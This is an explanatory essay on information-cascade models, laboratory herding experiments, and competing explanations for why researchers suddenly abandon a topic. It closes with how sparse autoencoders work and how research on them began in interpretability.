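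If the first use now has probability 4/14, the second 3/14 and uselessness 7/14, then $\lambda_1$ passes 1 after some adoptions while $\lambda_2$ is still below 1. After that, people reject only if they get a signal against the first use, and such a signal does not help distinguish the second use from uselessness. Further adoptions therefore raise $\lambda_1$ without limit and leave $\lambda_2$ unchanged, so the cascade never begins. Chen proves that if all three states are possible, people learn the right action with probability one from almost every starting point outside the cascade region.

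A small shock can then break a herd and lead people to the right action. Suppose that $\lambda_1$ is 1.4 and $\lambda_2$ is 1.05, so there is a cascade. A public result that favours uselessness over the second use by a factor of only 1.1 lowers $\lambda_2$ to 0.95. This takes people out of the cascade region, and from almost any point outside it they eventually learn the right action. In the two-state model with bounded signals, they would instead face a new risk of a wrong herd.

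The example is sensitive to the signal probabilities. When Chen changed them slightly in one direction, wrong herds became possible from every starting point that left all three states possible. A slight change in the other direction left the result intact. The starting point also stops mattering when the states lie on a scale, higher signals always favour higher states, and each action is best over one unbroken stretch of the scale. The question of how useful a method is overall may well meet these conditions, but a question about several separate uses may not.

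### When other people's choices change the payoff

The people in all these herds believe they are probably doing the right thing. With a payoff externality, a person can join a herd even though she doubts the method, because its popularity makes it worth more to her. In research, shared tools could make a popular method worth more in this way.

Bikhchandani and colleagues add such a term to the binary model. Let $d$ be the number of earlier adopters minus the number of earlier rejecters. The value of adopting rises by $\epsilon d$ and the value of rejecting falls by the same amount. Bob no longer tosses a coin when his signal contradicts Ann's choice, because the small extra payoff breaks the tie in favour of copying her. Everyone follows Ann, so the herd again reflects only one signal.

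It nevertheless hardens as it grows. For a follower with a contrary signal of her own, Ann's signal and hers cancel, so a contrary public signal of accuracy $q$ lowers her belief to $1 - q$. She rejects only if

$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \epsilon d$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a public signal must have accuracy above 0.60 to change her decision after ten adoptions, above 0.70 after twenty and above 0.90 after forty. After more than fifty adoptions, she adopts even if she knows the method does not work. Depth therefore grows with every adopter, although nobody has learned anything since Ann.

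Crowding has the opposite effect. Suppose each earlier person who chose an action lowers its value by 0.01 for the next person. Bob now follows his own signal when it contradicts Ann's, so two adoptions reveal two high signals and start a cascade. When adopters outnumber rejecters by more than 40, the next person rejects if her signal is low, because the crowding outweighs her expected gain. Her choice reveals her signal, so people start to learn again without any public news.

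Bikhchandani and colleagues report a result by Eyster and others that people come close to learning the truth as this kind of crowding cost approaches zero. The result requires a cost that keeps growing with the number of adopters. If the cost is modest and depends only on the share of people who chose each action, the standard conclusions still hold. Even when people learn the truth under growing costs, they may not herd on it. With a cost of 0.1 per person, people who are almost sure that the method works end up alternating between adopting and rejecting it, because the adopters' lead moves between nine and ten.

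The table compares how a herd of adopters responds to one weak contrary public signal under each condition.

| Condition | Response to a weak contrary public signal | Effect of a larger herd |
|---|---|---|
| Standard binary model | At $p = 0.7$, the next person uses her own signal again if the public signal's accuracy is above 0.567 | None |
| Followers count every adoption as independent evidence | None, except in a very young herd | Each adopter adds one to the number of contrary signals needed |
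| Followers partly imitate the share of earlier adopters | The next person is slightly less likely to adopt | The share of adopters moves more slowly |
| Private signals are unbounded | The next person is somewhat more likely to reject, and one rejection can overturn the herd | The public signal has less effect, but wrong herds still end |
| Some people always act on their own signals, and followers know how many | None in an old herd | Resistance grows, but wrong herds still end if the share of such people falls no faster than the best rate |
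| Three states, as in Chen's example | It can break the herd and lead people to learn the right action | None once a cascade has begun |
| Popularity raises the payoff | None beyond a small size | The herd becomes harder to break, and eventually no evidence is enough |
| Crowding lowers the payoff without limit | It breaks the herd if the herd is already large | The herd becomes easier to break, and eventually breaks without news |

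## Laboratory tests of how easily cascades break

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows every private signal and can see when people ignore theirs. Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the binary model this way in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held two marked "b" and one marked "a". The experimenters chose one urn at random. Six people in turn privately saw one ball from it, which indicated the right urn with probability 2/3, and guessed aloud which urn it was after hearing the earlier guesses. A correct guess earned $2 and a wrong one nothing.

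Cascades did form. When earlier guesses made it rational for people to guess against their own ball, they did so 70 percent of the time. In the same data, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, found rates of 64 percent after two identical guesses and 80 percent after five. In the model, the rate is 100 percent in both cases. People were reluctant to go against their own evidence, but less so after a longer run of identical guesses.

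Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that such herds arise for the reason the model gives. In their own experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained the guesses much better than Bayes' rule. Many guesses fit both rules, because a person whose ball agrees with the herd makes the same guess under either. In another of Anderson and Holt's treatments, urn A held six "a" balls and one "b", and urn B held five "a" balls and two "b". A "b" ball doubles the odds of urn B, while an "a" ball raises the odds of urn A by only a fifth, so one "b" outweighs three "a"s. Subjects departed from the model more often in this treatment, where counting guesses no longer gives the right answer, which also suggests limits to their reasoning.

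Anderson and Holt also tested fragility by showing everyone one or two extra balls after the fourth guess. In the model, the guesses in a cascade never carry more evidence than two balls, so a person who has seen at least two balls against the herd has no reason to prefer the herd's guess. According to Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, the cascade collapsed in only five of the 13 cases where this happened. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

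### Better-informed people who watch a herd

The same four economists had already described a larger test in a 2008 working paper, *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues). They recruited 96 undergraduates at the University of Strasbourg for six sessions of 16 students and 15 rounds each. In every session, nine students formed a "low line", whose signals were correct with probability 2/3, and seven formed a "high line", whose signals were correct with probability 4/5. The right answer was A with probability 0.55 and B with 0.45, which ruled out ties.

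The low line guessed in sequence, as in the urn experiment. From third place onwards, a high-line student guessed alongside each low-line student. The high-line student had seen the same earlier low-line guesses but had a more accurate private signal. Nobody saw the high line's guesses. All the students knew how accurate each line's signals were, and they learned the right answer after each round. They earned 10 French francs, about $1.33, for a correct guess and lost 5 francs for a wrong one.

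A signal of accuracy 4/5 multiplies the odds by four, as do two signals of accuracy 2/3 together. A high-line student whose signal contradicts the herd therefore has the same strength of evidence as an ordinary follower who has a contrary private signal and then sees a contrary public signal of equal accuracy. In the model, anyone with this evidence breaks away from the herd. The student's belief that the herd is right should be 0.38 in a cascade on A and 0.45 in a cascade on B, however long the cascade has lasted.

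High-line students faced this situation 107 times and broke with the herd only a third of the time. The table shows how both lines behaved when a student's own signal contradicted the herd, with the number of cases in brackets. The lead is the number by which one guess outnumbers the other.

| Lead of the herd's guess | Low line: followed the herd | High line: broke with the herd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% (25) | – |
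| 2 | 64% (33) | 65% (26) |
| 3 | 76% (29) | 50% (14) |
| 4 | 84% (19) | 24% (17) |
| 5 or more | 88% (60) | 15% (50) |
| The model's prediction | 100% | 100% |

The low line moved closer to the model as the herd grew, while the high line moved further away. These figures exclude guesses made after a sequence that should never occur under the model, but Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found similar results when they included them.

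The fall from 65 to 15 percent is large, but all the high-line cases come from the same 42 students, and the share of breaks ranged from 20 to 53 percent between sessions. Carelessness alone does not explain the fall well. By the model's probabilities, a high-line student who wrongly stayed with the herd lost an average of 3.6 francs in a cascade on A and 1.5 francs in a cascade on B. Such small stakes might explain some mistakes, but they were the same after eight guesses as after two, so they do not explain why students broke long herds less often.

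### What the students believed

Choices alone do not show why somebody joined a herd. Celen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore also asked their subjects about their beliefs. In three of the Strasbourg sessions, students likewise stated the probability of each answer as the round went on, which produced 5,535 reports. A student who gave the wrong answer a probability of $x$ earned $0.25(1-x^2)$ francs. Under this rule, a student earns the most on average by reporting her true belief.

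The students interpreted their own signals well. Those who went first and had a signal for A put its probability at 66 percent on average, where Bayes' rule gives 71 percent. Those with a signal for B put the probability of A at 35 percent, where Bayes' rule gives 38 percent. About 97 percent of guesses agreed with the beliefs the students had just stated.

The students differed from the model in how they read other people's guesses. In the model, the social belief in A is 71 percent after the first guess of A and stays there. The students' belief rose with each further guess, roughly as it would if every guess revealed a new independent signal, in which case it would reach about 98 percent after five guesses. Once the lead was more than about three, high-line students trusted the herd over their own contrary signal.

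This looks like the naive head-counting that Eyster and Rabin described. But the later guesses in Strasbourg carried some information, because many low-line students followed their own signals when, according to the model, they should have copied. After two identical guesses, a student with a contrary signal copied them only 64 percent of the time. A third guess of A therefore had probability $0.67 + 0.33 \times 0.64 = 0.88$ if A was right and $0.33 + 0.67 \times 0.64 = 0.76$ if B was right. It multiplied the odds of A by about 1.16, compared with 1 in the model and 2 for a head-counter.

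A rough calculation with the rates in the table puts the odds of A after five guesses of A at about 5 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 under the model and 39 to 1 from head-counting. A contrary signal of accuracy 4/5 divides the odds by four, to about 1.2 to 1, still slightly in favour of A. So a high-line student who stayed with a long herd was probably right, but far too confident.

The students' results fit this calculation. High-line students guessed correctly 78.25 percent of the time, compared with 76.19 percent if they had followed the model. The difference of 13 guesses out of 630 came from students who had a wrong signal but guessed correctly by following the herd. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues conclude that the stability of the herds reflected efficient behaviour by the high line. The gain is so small that it is safer to say that following a long herd was no worse than breaking with it.

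Low-line students were correct 77.28 percent of the time, compared with 81.36 percent for the model, because they kept following wrong signals when they should have copied others.

### Reasoning about other people's reasoning

Kübler and Weizsäcker found a similar distrust of other people in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory* (2004), which Ziegelmeyer and colleagues summarise. In their version of the urn experiment, each person chose whether to pay a small price for a signal. In the model, only the first person should buy one, and everyone else should copy her. People bought more signals than the model predicts, as if they considered the first guess weak evidence, though most followed the majority once it was large.

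To explain this, Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated how reliable people think others are at each step of reasoning. People expected others to make more errors than they made themselves, and they thought others trusted people even less than they did.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the Strasbourg data. In it, a number $\lambda$ measures how strongly a difference in expected payoff influences a choice. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 0 guesses at random, and someone with a very high $\lambda$ almost always picks the better option. There is a separate $\lambda$ for a student's own guesses, for the guesses of others as she imagines them, and for the guesses of third people as she imagines others imagining them:

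| | Low line | High line |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own guesses | 3.49 | 1.97 |
| What she attributes to others | 2.52 | 5.34 |
| What she thinks others attribute to third people | 1.81 | 0.86 |

High-line students thus treated low-line students as very reliable but as having little trust in each other. A reliable person who does not copy others provides independent evidence, which explains why the high line gave each guess so much weight. The estimate of 5.34 is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 3.35 to 17.32), but it is clearly above the high line's estimate for itself.

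### Longer lines and herds that correct themselves

Participants in Strasbourg saw at most eight earlier guesses. In *Self-correcting information cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues used longer lines, of 20 and 40 people, with signals that were correct 5/9 or 2/3 of the time. In the model, almost every such line ends in an unbroken cascade. But Ziegelmeyer and colleagues report that unbroken cascades were rare, especially in long lines and with weak signals, because someone with a contrary signal nearly always broke away.

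When a herd on the wrong choice broke, a herd on the correct one usually replaced it. Later participants could learn from dissenters, as they do from the revealers in the model by Peres and colleagues, but in the laboratory people dissented out of ordinary reluctance to copy. Goeree and colleagues explained that reluctance by supposing that people count their own signal as more than one signal.

Still, long herds were hard to break in this experiment too. When signals were correct two-thirds of the time, fewer than 10 percent of herds with about a dozen identical guesses collapsed at the next guess.

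Weizsäcker's meta-study, *Do we follow others when we should?* (2010), combined 13 experiments based on the binary model. According to Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, he found that when past results showed that people would do better to go against their own signal, they did so less than half the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply count earlier choices, since someone who did that would follow the majority at least as readily as someone who reasoned correctly.

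Overconfidence in one's own signal and neglect of redundancy, the error of Eyster and Rabin's naive followers, could each distort a herd. A task with only two possible guesses makes these errors hard to tell apart, so Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, had people state in turn their beliefs about the value of a good, after seeing a private signal and all earlier statements. Neglect of redundancy would give the first few signals too much weight, while overconfidence would lead each person to give too much weight to her own. The results matched the overconfidence model and contradicted both the redundancy-neglect model and fully rational play.

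This makes naive herding doubtful as a general account of how people follow others, but it does not overturn the Strasbourg result. Statements of belief give later people much more information than guesses of A or B, and may make repetition easier to notice. Neither naive herding nor overconfidence explains all the data from the two-guess experiments. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues point out that naive herding predicts extreme confidence in long herds but not the early reluctance to join them. Overconfidence explains that reluctance, but does not by itself explain why better-informed students gave in to long herds.

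Short laboratory herds therefore break more easily than the model predicts, and long ones break less easily. An ordinary private signal often breaks a herd of two or three, which should not happen in the model. After five or more identical guesses, evidence as strong as two private signals usually fails to break the herd, although in the model it always should. These experiments give little reason to see the collapse of a large, long-established research topic after one modest negative result as normal cascade behaviour.

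### From urns to research topics

Most of the subjects were students, but this matters less than one might expect. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) compared students with market professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that the professionals also followed other people's wrong choices against their own signals.

A bigger problem is that participants in these experiments know the odds. A high-line student in Strasbourg could work out that her signal was worth exactly two of the signals behind the herd. A researcher who reads a negative result has to judge how reliable it is and how good her colleagues' unpublished evidence was. If she misjudges either, she may wrongly stay with a topic or wrongly abandon it. The balls in an urn experiment are also independent draws, whereas researchers who use the same models, data and code can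 all make the same mistake. Urn experiments with stated accuracies therefore cannot show how people weigh a public result against a herd when they don't know how accurate or independent the evidence is.

Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, notes that the urn task has the same correct answer for everyone, while in many other herds the best choice varies between people or depends on others' approval. A research topic, for example, can suit one team's skills and not another's. The Strasbourg students also could not talk to each other, whereas researchers can ask colleagues why they chose their topics.

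Each student also made a single guess per round and had nothing invested in an earlier one, whereas a researcher or team that makes an exit, meaning that they stop working on a topic, may be abandoning years of work. The Strasbourg design measured whether well-informed people leave a herd, but it could not measure how many others follow when they leave in public, because it hid the high line's guesses from the low line.

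## Other causes of a sudden exit from a research topic, and how to tell them apart

Processes other than a broken cascade can also empty a field soon after one negative result. Urn experiments exclude most of them by design, since participants don't compete for jobs or learn of a better option. Outside the laboratory, Bikhchandani and colleagues had to judge which cases were likely cascades, and in 1992 they listed their criteria.

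### The criteria for a cascade

Four of the criteria concern the model's assumptions: people choose in sequence, they combine private information with what earlier people did, they learn from others' actions rather than from talk, and no sanctions or payoff externalities push them towards the same choice. Three more concern the model's implications: the behaviour is local or idiosyncratic, so it has little to do with which action is better; it is fragile; and some people ignore their private signals.

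Bikhchandani and colleagues include tonsillectomy among their examples. For decades surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies or other definitive public evidence in favour of the operation. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and nobody could find any explanation except differences in medical opinion. The operation later became less common. Bikhchandani and colleagues quote a critical report by an English medical committee, but they do not show that it, or any other single piece of news, started the decline. They also looked for fragile behaviour when they chose their examples, so we cannot use those examples to test whether cascades are fragile.

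Research topics meet some of the criteria. Researchers choose topics at different times, which is close enough to a sequence, since Bikhchandani and colleagues do not require a strict one. In the binary model, a person needs only the number of adopters minus the number of rejecters, not the full history. A researcher can count the papers on a topic, but nobody lists the people who considered it and declined, so she sees only the adopters. She also has private information, such as pilot studies that she never wrote up.

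The criterion about talk is only partly met, because researchers publish evidence and discuss it. But if they write up their successes and leave their failures unpublished, readers see real evidence that is biased toward success.

Research clearly fails the criterion about externalities, since credit, reviewers and jobs all depend on what other people work on. This does not always count against a cascade, because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, the case for an informational cause is stronger when people make the same choice even though externalities discourage it. An example would be a topic that keeps growing while each newcomer can expect less credit, provided that shared tools and friendly reviewers do not make up for the loss.

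In a cascade, by definition, people ignore their private signals, and this is the hardest thing to check. Queues for kidney transplants are much closer to the model than research is, because the order is fixed and a patient gains nothing by agreeing with the others. A 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites evidence that patients refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them refused.

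### Public evidence that adds up

The simplest rival explanation is that researchers all read the same published results and each decides, without copying the others, to leave when the results no longer justify staying. The exit can be sudden even if the evidence arrives gradually, because a researcher either works on a topic or does not.

Suppose early successes have put the odds that a method works at 9 to 1. Three independent negative results then appear, each with an accuracy of 0.7. Each divides the odds by 2.33, so they fall to 3.9, then 1.65, then 0.71. The first two results change nobody's choice, but everyone leaves after the third, even though it is no stronger than the others. An observer who looks only at the third result will mistakenly think that a small public signal broke a cascade. To avoid this, the observer has to add up all the earlier public evidence as well.

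A whole field can switch theories because of a slight difference in the evidence, without a cascade. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a forum essay, discusses a case from the philosopher Philip Kitcher in which the evidence for one theory comes to slightly outweigh the evidence for a rival that had been ahead. Each scientist is then rational to switch, although Kitcher argues that the community would do better to spread its effort than to put it all into whichever theory is slightly ahead. He also assumes that most scientists can see which theory the evidence favors, so they don't need to infer it from each other's choices.

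If public evidence caused the exit, a researcher who could read the results but not see what her colleagues were doing would leave too. Whether she returns after favourable results depends on how far the evidence has moved the odds past the point of indifference. In the example, a single favourable result of accuracy 0.7 raises the odds from 0.71 back to 1.65, and everyone returns. If one negative result of accuracy 0.99 had ended the topic instead, the odds would have fallen from 9 to 0.09, and it would take three favourable results of accuracy 0.7 to bring people back.

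### Doubts that build up in private

People may also leave together without any public news. Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, describe this in three stages. At first, routine behaviour keeps information of common interest private. Private information then reaches a threshold at which some people change what they do, and their actions reveal it to everyone else. The others then react to these first departures.

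In *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, Murto and Välimäki (2010) worked out how such departures unfold. In research terms, each team pays a running cost to stay on a topic. Successes arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ if the method suits the team, and never arrive otherwise. After one success, a team knows the method suits it and stays for good, but other teams see only that it is still there. A team without a success becomes more doubtful over time. It can leave at any time but cannot return.

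In the simplest case, the method works for every team or for none. Suppose the odds that it works start at even and $\lambda$ is one success a year. After $\tau$ years without a success, a team that works alone puts the odds at $e^{-\tau}$. If its costs lead it to give up once its belief falls to 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, it leaves after $\ln 4$ years, about 17 months.

A team in a group need not leave at that point, because the other teams are still there and may have had successes. From then on, an unsuccessful team's belief stays near 0.2, because each month without a success lowers it by as much as a month in which nobody leaves raises it.

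Then one team leaves. At 17 months, a team has a 25 percent chance of being unsuccessful if the method works and a 100 percent chance if it does not. The departure therefore divides the odds that the method works by four, and every other unsuccessful team's belief that it works drops from 0.20 to about 0.06. Each of them would now like to leave. But if they all left at once, a team that waited a moment longer could tell from the number of departures whether anybody had succeeded, and it would lose very little by waiting. So in equilibrium each unsuccessful team leaves with a probability just high enough to make leaving and waiting equally attractive.

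In a large field, the paper's formulas give an average of 1.85 further exits in the next round if the method does not work and 0.46 if it does. The wave ends when a round with no exits restores the belief of 0.2, or when every unsuccessful team has left. At 17 months, a wave ends in complete collapse three times out of four if the method does not work. If the method works, this almost never happens, and only a few teams leave.

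From the seventeenth month, a useless method collapses at the rate $\lambda$, so it survives for another year on average. The field lasts about 29 months in all, though no team has ever had a success. If a thousand teams had compared notes after the first month, they would have known almost for certain whether the method worked, because about 80 of them would already have had a success if it did. Murto and Välimäki wrote in *Learning in a Model of Exit*, an earlier version of the paper, that everyone's payoff is well below what they could get by sharing information. In this equilibrium, teams expect to do no better than if each worked alone, because they are less likely to abandon a method that works but stay too long with one that does not, and the two effects cancel out.

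This differs from a cascade because people do act on their private evidence, but late. There should be unpublished failures from before the exit, and the teams that stay should be those that have had successes themselves. Since exit is final in the model, it can't be used to predict whether people will return to the topic. But after a complete collapse, everyone has learned that nobody had succeeded, and one modest positive result should not outweigh that.

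The model probably exaggerates how little teams know about each other. Researchers complain to friends at conferences, and a few candid conversations would end the long wait. The model is most plausible where a failed attempt is embarrassing to admit or too dull to write up.

### Credit, reviewers and jobs

Murto and Välimäki left out payoff externalities, but a researcher may leave a topic because of what her colleagues do rather than what they know. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit for it. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens describes his earlier argument that this rule brings the distribution of scientists among research programmes close to what is best for society. In this account, unpromising ideas attract few people, and fashionable but oversubscribed ones lose them. He then examines how the rule can fail to produce such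 a distribution.

When the priority rule works as Strevens hopes, bad news about a topic makes only some of its researchers leave. Suppose the people working on a topic share 100 units of credit a year equally, and each could get one unit a year on any other topic. A hundred researchers will work on it. If bad news reduces the total to 60 units, forty leave and the other sixty have no reason to follow, because each exit increases the share of those who remain.

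A collapse needs the opposite effect, where each exit makes the topic less attractive. This can happen when researchers rely on colleagues to review their papers, cite them and hire their students. Let $m$ be the probability that the method works, let $x$ be the share of colleagues who are still on the topic, and let the gain from staying be

$$m + 0.4x - 0.5$$

with a gain of zero from leaving. If everyone else stays, a researcher stays as long as $m$ is above 0.1. If everyone else leaves, she stays only if $m$ is above 0.5. At $m = 0.3$, the topic can therefore be full or empty, and either state can last.

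People need only change what they expect of each other to move from one to the other. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that when everyone expects others to switch, each person benefits from switching too, and that a central authority might prepare people for the change. In research, a large funder or laboratory could do this, and its announcement could lead researchers to abandon a topic even if the announcement contained no evidence about the method.

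Once a topic has emptied, a positive result that raises the belief $m$ from 0.3 to 0.45 brings nobody back, although a belief of 0.11 was enough to keep people there when the topic was full. Researchers return only if the evidence becomes much stronger or if enough of them expect the others to return as well.

The desire for recognition can also cause regular swings in research. *Research Cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2010) models scientists who want recognition from other scientists and divide their effort between existing fields and new ones. In some conditions, they alternate between periods of inventing new fields and periods of developing existing ones.

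If credit is the cause, people leave without changing their minds about the method. An anonymous survey could show this, since researchers who still rate the method highly have no reason to hide it there. Students and others who will soon need a job should also leave before people with secure posts.

Credit and cascades can also combine to cause an exit. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine a journal referee who learns that two other journals have rejected the paper he is reviewing. He cannot judge its quality perfectly, so the earlier rejections incline him to reject it too. If reviewers treat a whole topic this way, the cascade is among the reviewers, and authors leave because they expect rejection. Bikhchandani and colleagues say that in most real cases, informational effects are mixed with sanctions, externalities and a preference for conformity.

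### Following a better-informed leader

In Result 1 of the 1992 paper, everyone copies the best-informed person if she chooses first. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought it plausible that she would, because she loses the least by choosing early. They admitted that complete control by one person is often unrealistic and expected leaders to have disproportionate influence instead.

A leader's exit from an established topic can be just as powerful. Suppose that private signals have accuracy 0.7, that a cascade has put the odds that the method works at 3.05 to 1, and that everyone knows the leader is right nine times out of ten. Her exit divides the odds by nine, to 0.34. A follower whose own signal favours the method multiplies this by 2.33 and gets 0.79. This is still below 1, so she leaves too. If the leader were somewhat less accurate, her exit would only make the others use their own signals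 again.

Strictly speaking, followers who leave a topic regardless of their own evidence are in an information cascade. But following a leader out is still a rival explanation to the standard account of a broken herd, in which a weak public signal is enough to make researchers leave because the herd was based on so little evidence. A highly reliable leader can prompt researchers to leave a topic even when a good deal of evidence supports it.

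Followers can also misread an exit. If a large laboratory leaves a topic because it has a better use for its staff, its exit reveals little about the method and matters even less to a small group without that alternative. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected cascades to start later, and to be less likely, when the value of a choice differs between people, because other people's decisions are then less relevant. But they warned that people who don't know how others' circumstances differ may copy a choice that is wrong for their own.

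If people are following a leader, she should leave first, followed by those who know of her choice and trust her judgement. Exits may jump from one community to another through someone both can see, as in the 1992 paper's example of a person who observes a French cascade and a British one and breaks one of them. The followers' own results distinguish this explanation from private doubts. People who follow a leader may have had good results, whereas people in an exit wave have had none.

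One could also compare how the field reacts to similar negative results from a famous laboratory and an obscure one. A stronger reaction to the famous laboratory would suggest deference, but its work may also be more careful, in which case readers would be right to give it more weight.

### An exhausted topic or a better method

People also leave topics that have succeeded. In *Collective Progress Dynamics of Exit Waves*, Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv model a team whose members search together and build each discovery on the last. The quality of their discoveries varies randomly along a continuous path. Each member decides when to stop and use the best discovery so far, and does so when current results have fallen a certain distance below it.

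If results have no upward or downward trend and typically move by one unit a month, a lone searcher who stops once they are three units below the best so far will search for nine months on average. The best discovery will be, on average, three units better than the starting point. The searcher gives up with a useful discovery, without anyone having shown that the topic was a mistake.

In the model by Cetemen and colleagues, team members jointly control how widely the team searches, and the search narrows after a member leaves. Several members may stop at the same moment, even if they differ from one another. Someone who counts only the people still working on the topic cannot distinguish these simultaneous exits from a loss of faith in the topic.

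The arrival of a better method can also cause a sudden exit, especially from a topic in a cascade. In the binary model at $p = 0.7$, a researcher in an adoption herd with a contrary signal believes that the method works with probability 0.567. The adoption cost is 0.5, so she expects to gain only 0.067. She switches to any new method with a higher expected gain, while a colleague with a favourable signal, who expects to gain 0.377 from the old method, may stay. The new method therefore breaks the cascade without any news about the old one. If the new method's expected gain is above 0.377, everyone switches.

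When researchers leave a topic because it is exhausted or has a better competitor, they move to a recognisable new topic or method and often take their old tools with them. Those who can use the new method most easily should leave first. Another success with the old method brings them back only if it opens up new problems to study or makes the method better than its competitor.

### Observations that separate the explanations

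The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Explanation | Size of the news | Unpublished contrary evidence beforehand | Order and breadth of exits | Return after good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cascade breaks and reverses | Small | Some people have it but ignore it | People first divide according to their own evidence, and then nearly all leave | Fairly easy |
| Public evidence adds up | Large in total, or slight if opinion was already balanced; the last result may be small | Not needed | Everyone who accepts the evidence leaves, whether or not others do | Only if the good news outweighs the bad |
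| Private doubts come out | None needed | Widespread | Unsuccessful teams leave in bursts, and successful ones stay | Unlikely after a complete collapse |
| Credit, reviewers and jobs | None needed, if people expect others to leave | Not needed | People who depend most on others' approval leave first; exits are partial if crowding is the cause | Only if people expect others to return, or if the evidence is very strong |
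| People follow a leader | The leader's exit is enough | Not needed; followers may have favourable evidence | The leader leaves first, then those who trust her | Likely if the leader returns |
| The topic is exhausted or a better method appears | Little or none about the old method | Not needed, though new results may be getting worse | People who can best use the alternative leave first | Only if the old method overtakes the alternative |

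The entry on returns after a cascade follows from the binary model. When a cascade of rejection replaces a cascade of adoption, it rests on as little information as the old one did, so one favourable public result can break it just as easily. If researchers stay away from a topic after several good results, their absence is therefore hard to explain as a simple cascade.

A sudden exit after minor news is only weak evidence of a cascade, because four of the other explanations require no news about the method. Evidence about what researchers privately knew is much more useful. If most of those who left had quietly failed with the method, private doubts are the likely cause. If most had done well with it, they were probably following a leader or moving to work that would earn them more credit.

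This is also the hardest evidence to get. Failed experiments rarely leave a public record, and interviews are unreliable because a researcher who has just left a topic has good reason to recall that she always doubted it. Dated laboratory notes or forecasts from before the news would be better, but few groups keep them, and fewer would show them to outsiders. Even good records would not prove that someone had ignored her own evidence, because that depends on what she would have done if her results had been different.

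The order of exits is easier to observe, but it can be misread because a paper may appear many months after the work on it ended. A team that quit before a negative result can therefore seem to be still active after it. Most teams also leave without an announcement, though the dates of code changes, job advertisements and project proposals can help narrow down when they left. Researchers' later papers often show where they went next and whether they still use the old tools.

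The size of the news is public, but the strength of the evidence is a matter of judgement, and anyone who knows that the field collapsed will be tempted to judge it strong. Specialists from a neighbouring field who have not heard what followed could rate the result instead.

A return to the topic may take years to observe, and it requires favorable new results. Few people remain in an abandoned topic to produce them, so a long period without such results may only mean that nobody has looked.

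## How research on sparse autoencoders grew, 2022 to 2024

A negative result can break a cascade only if there was one. Whether researchers adopted SAEs by copying each other depends on what evidence they could see for themselves, which depends partly on how the method works.

### How an SAE works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. As a language model processes text, each of its internal units, or neurons, produces a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by finding out what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue,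 web requests and Korean text.

One possible cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction. The concepts do not interfere much as long as only a few of them are present at once. An SAE tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a list of activations $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

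Each $i$ labels one unit in the SAE's dictionary, called a latent. The latent has a direction $d_i$ of length one, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active. On any given text, $f_i(x)$ is zero for most latents. The constant $b$ is the same for every text. The dictionary is usually much wider than the layer it describes. Bricken and colleagues used between 512 and 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

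Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the reconstructed activations are from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. After training, they look at the texts that activate a latent and try to work out what it stands for.

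The penalty distorts the result in at least two ways. One is shrinkage, in which a latent comes out too weak. For example, if a single latent $f$ has to reproduce the number 2 and the loss is $(2-f)^2 + f$, the loss is lowest when $f$ is 1.5.

The penalty can also lead an SAE to learn the wrong latents. Suppose a model stores "red" and "square" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 in a text about a red square. The penalty is $2\lambda$ for an SAE with one latent for each direction. It is only $1.41\lambda$ for an SAE with a single "red square" latent, which points halfway between the two and reproduces the activations just as well. Training therefore favours the combined latent, even if the language model handles colour and shape separately.

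A low loss therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, and nobody has a list of those concepts to check against. With artificial data, researchers know the true directions, and experiments show that how many an SAE recovers depends heavily on its settings. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, an SAE recovered 98.4 percent of the true directions when 20 latents could be active at once, but only 23.4 percent when 50 could.

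### The founding papers

The idea of breaking activations into sparse parts was already several years old in December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They built artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and a simple sparse autoencoder recovered almost all of those directions. They had not expected such a basic method to work.

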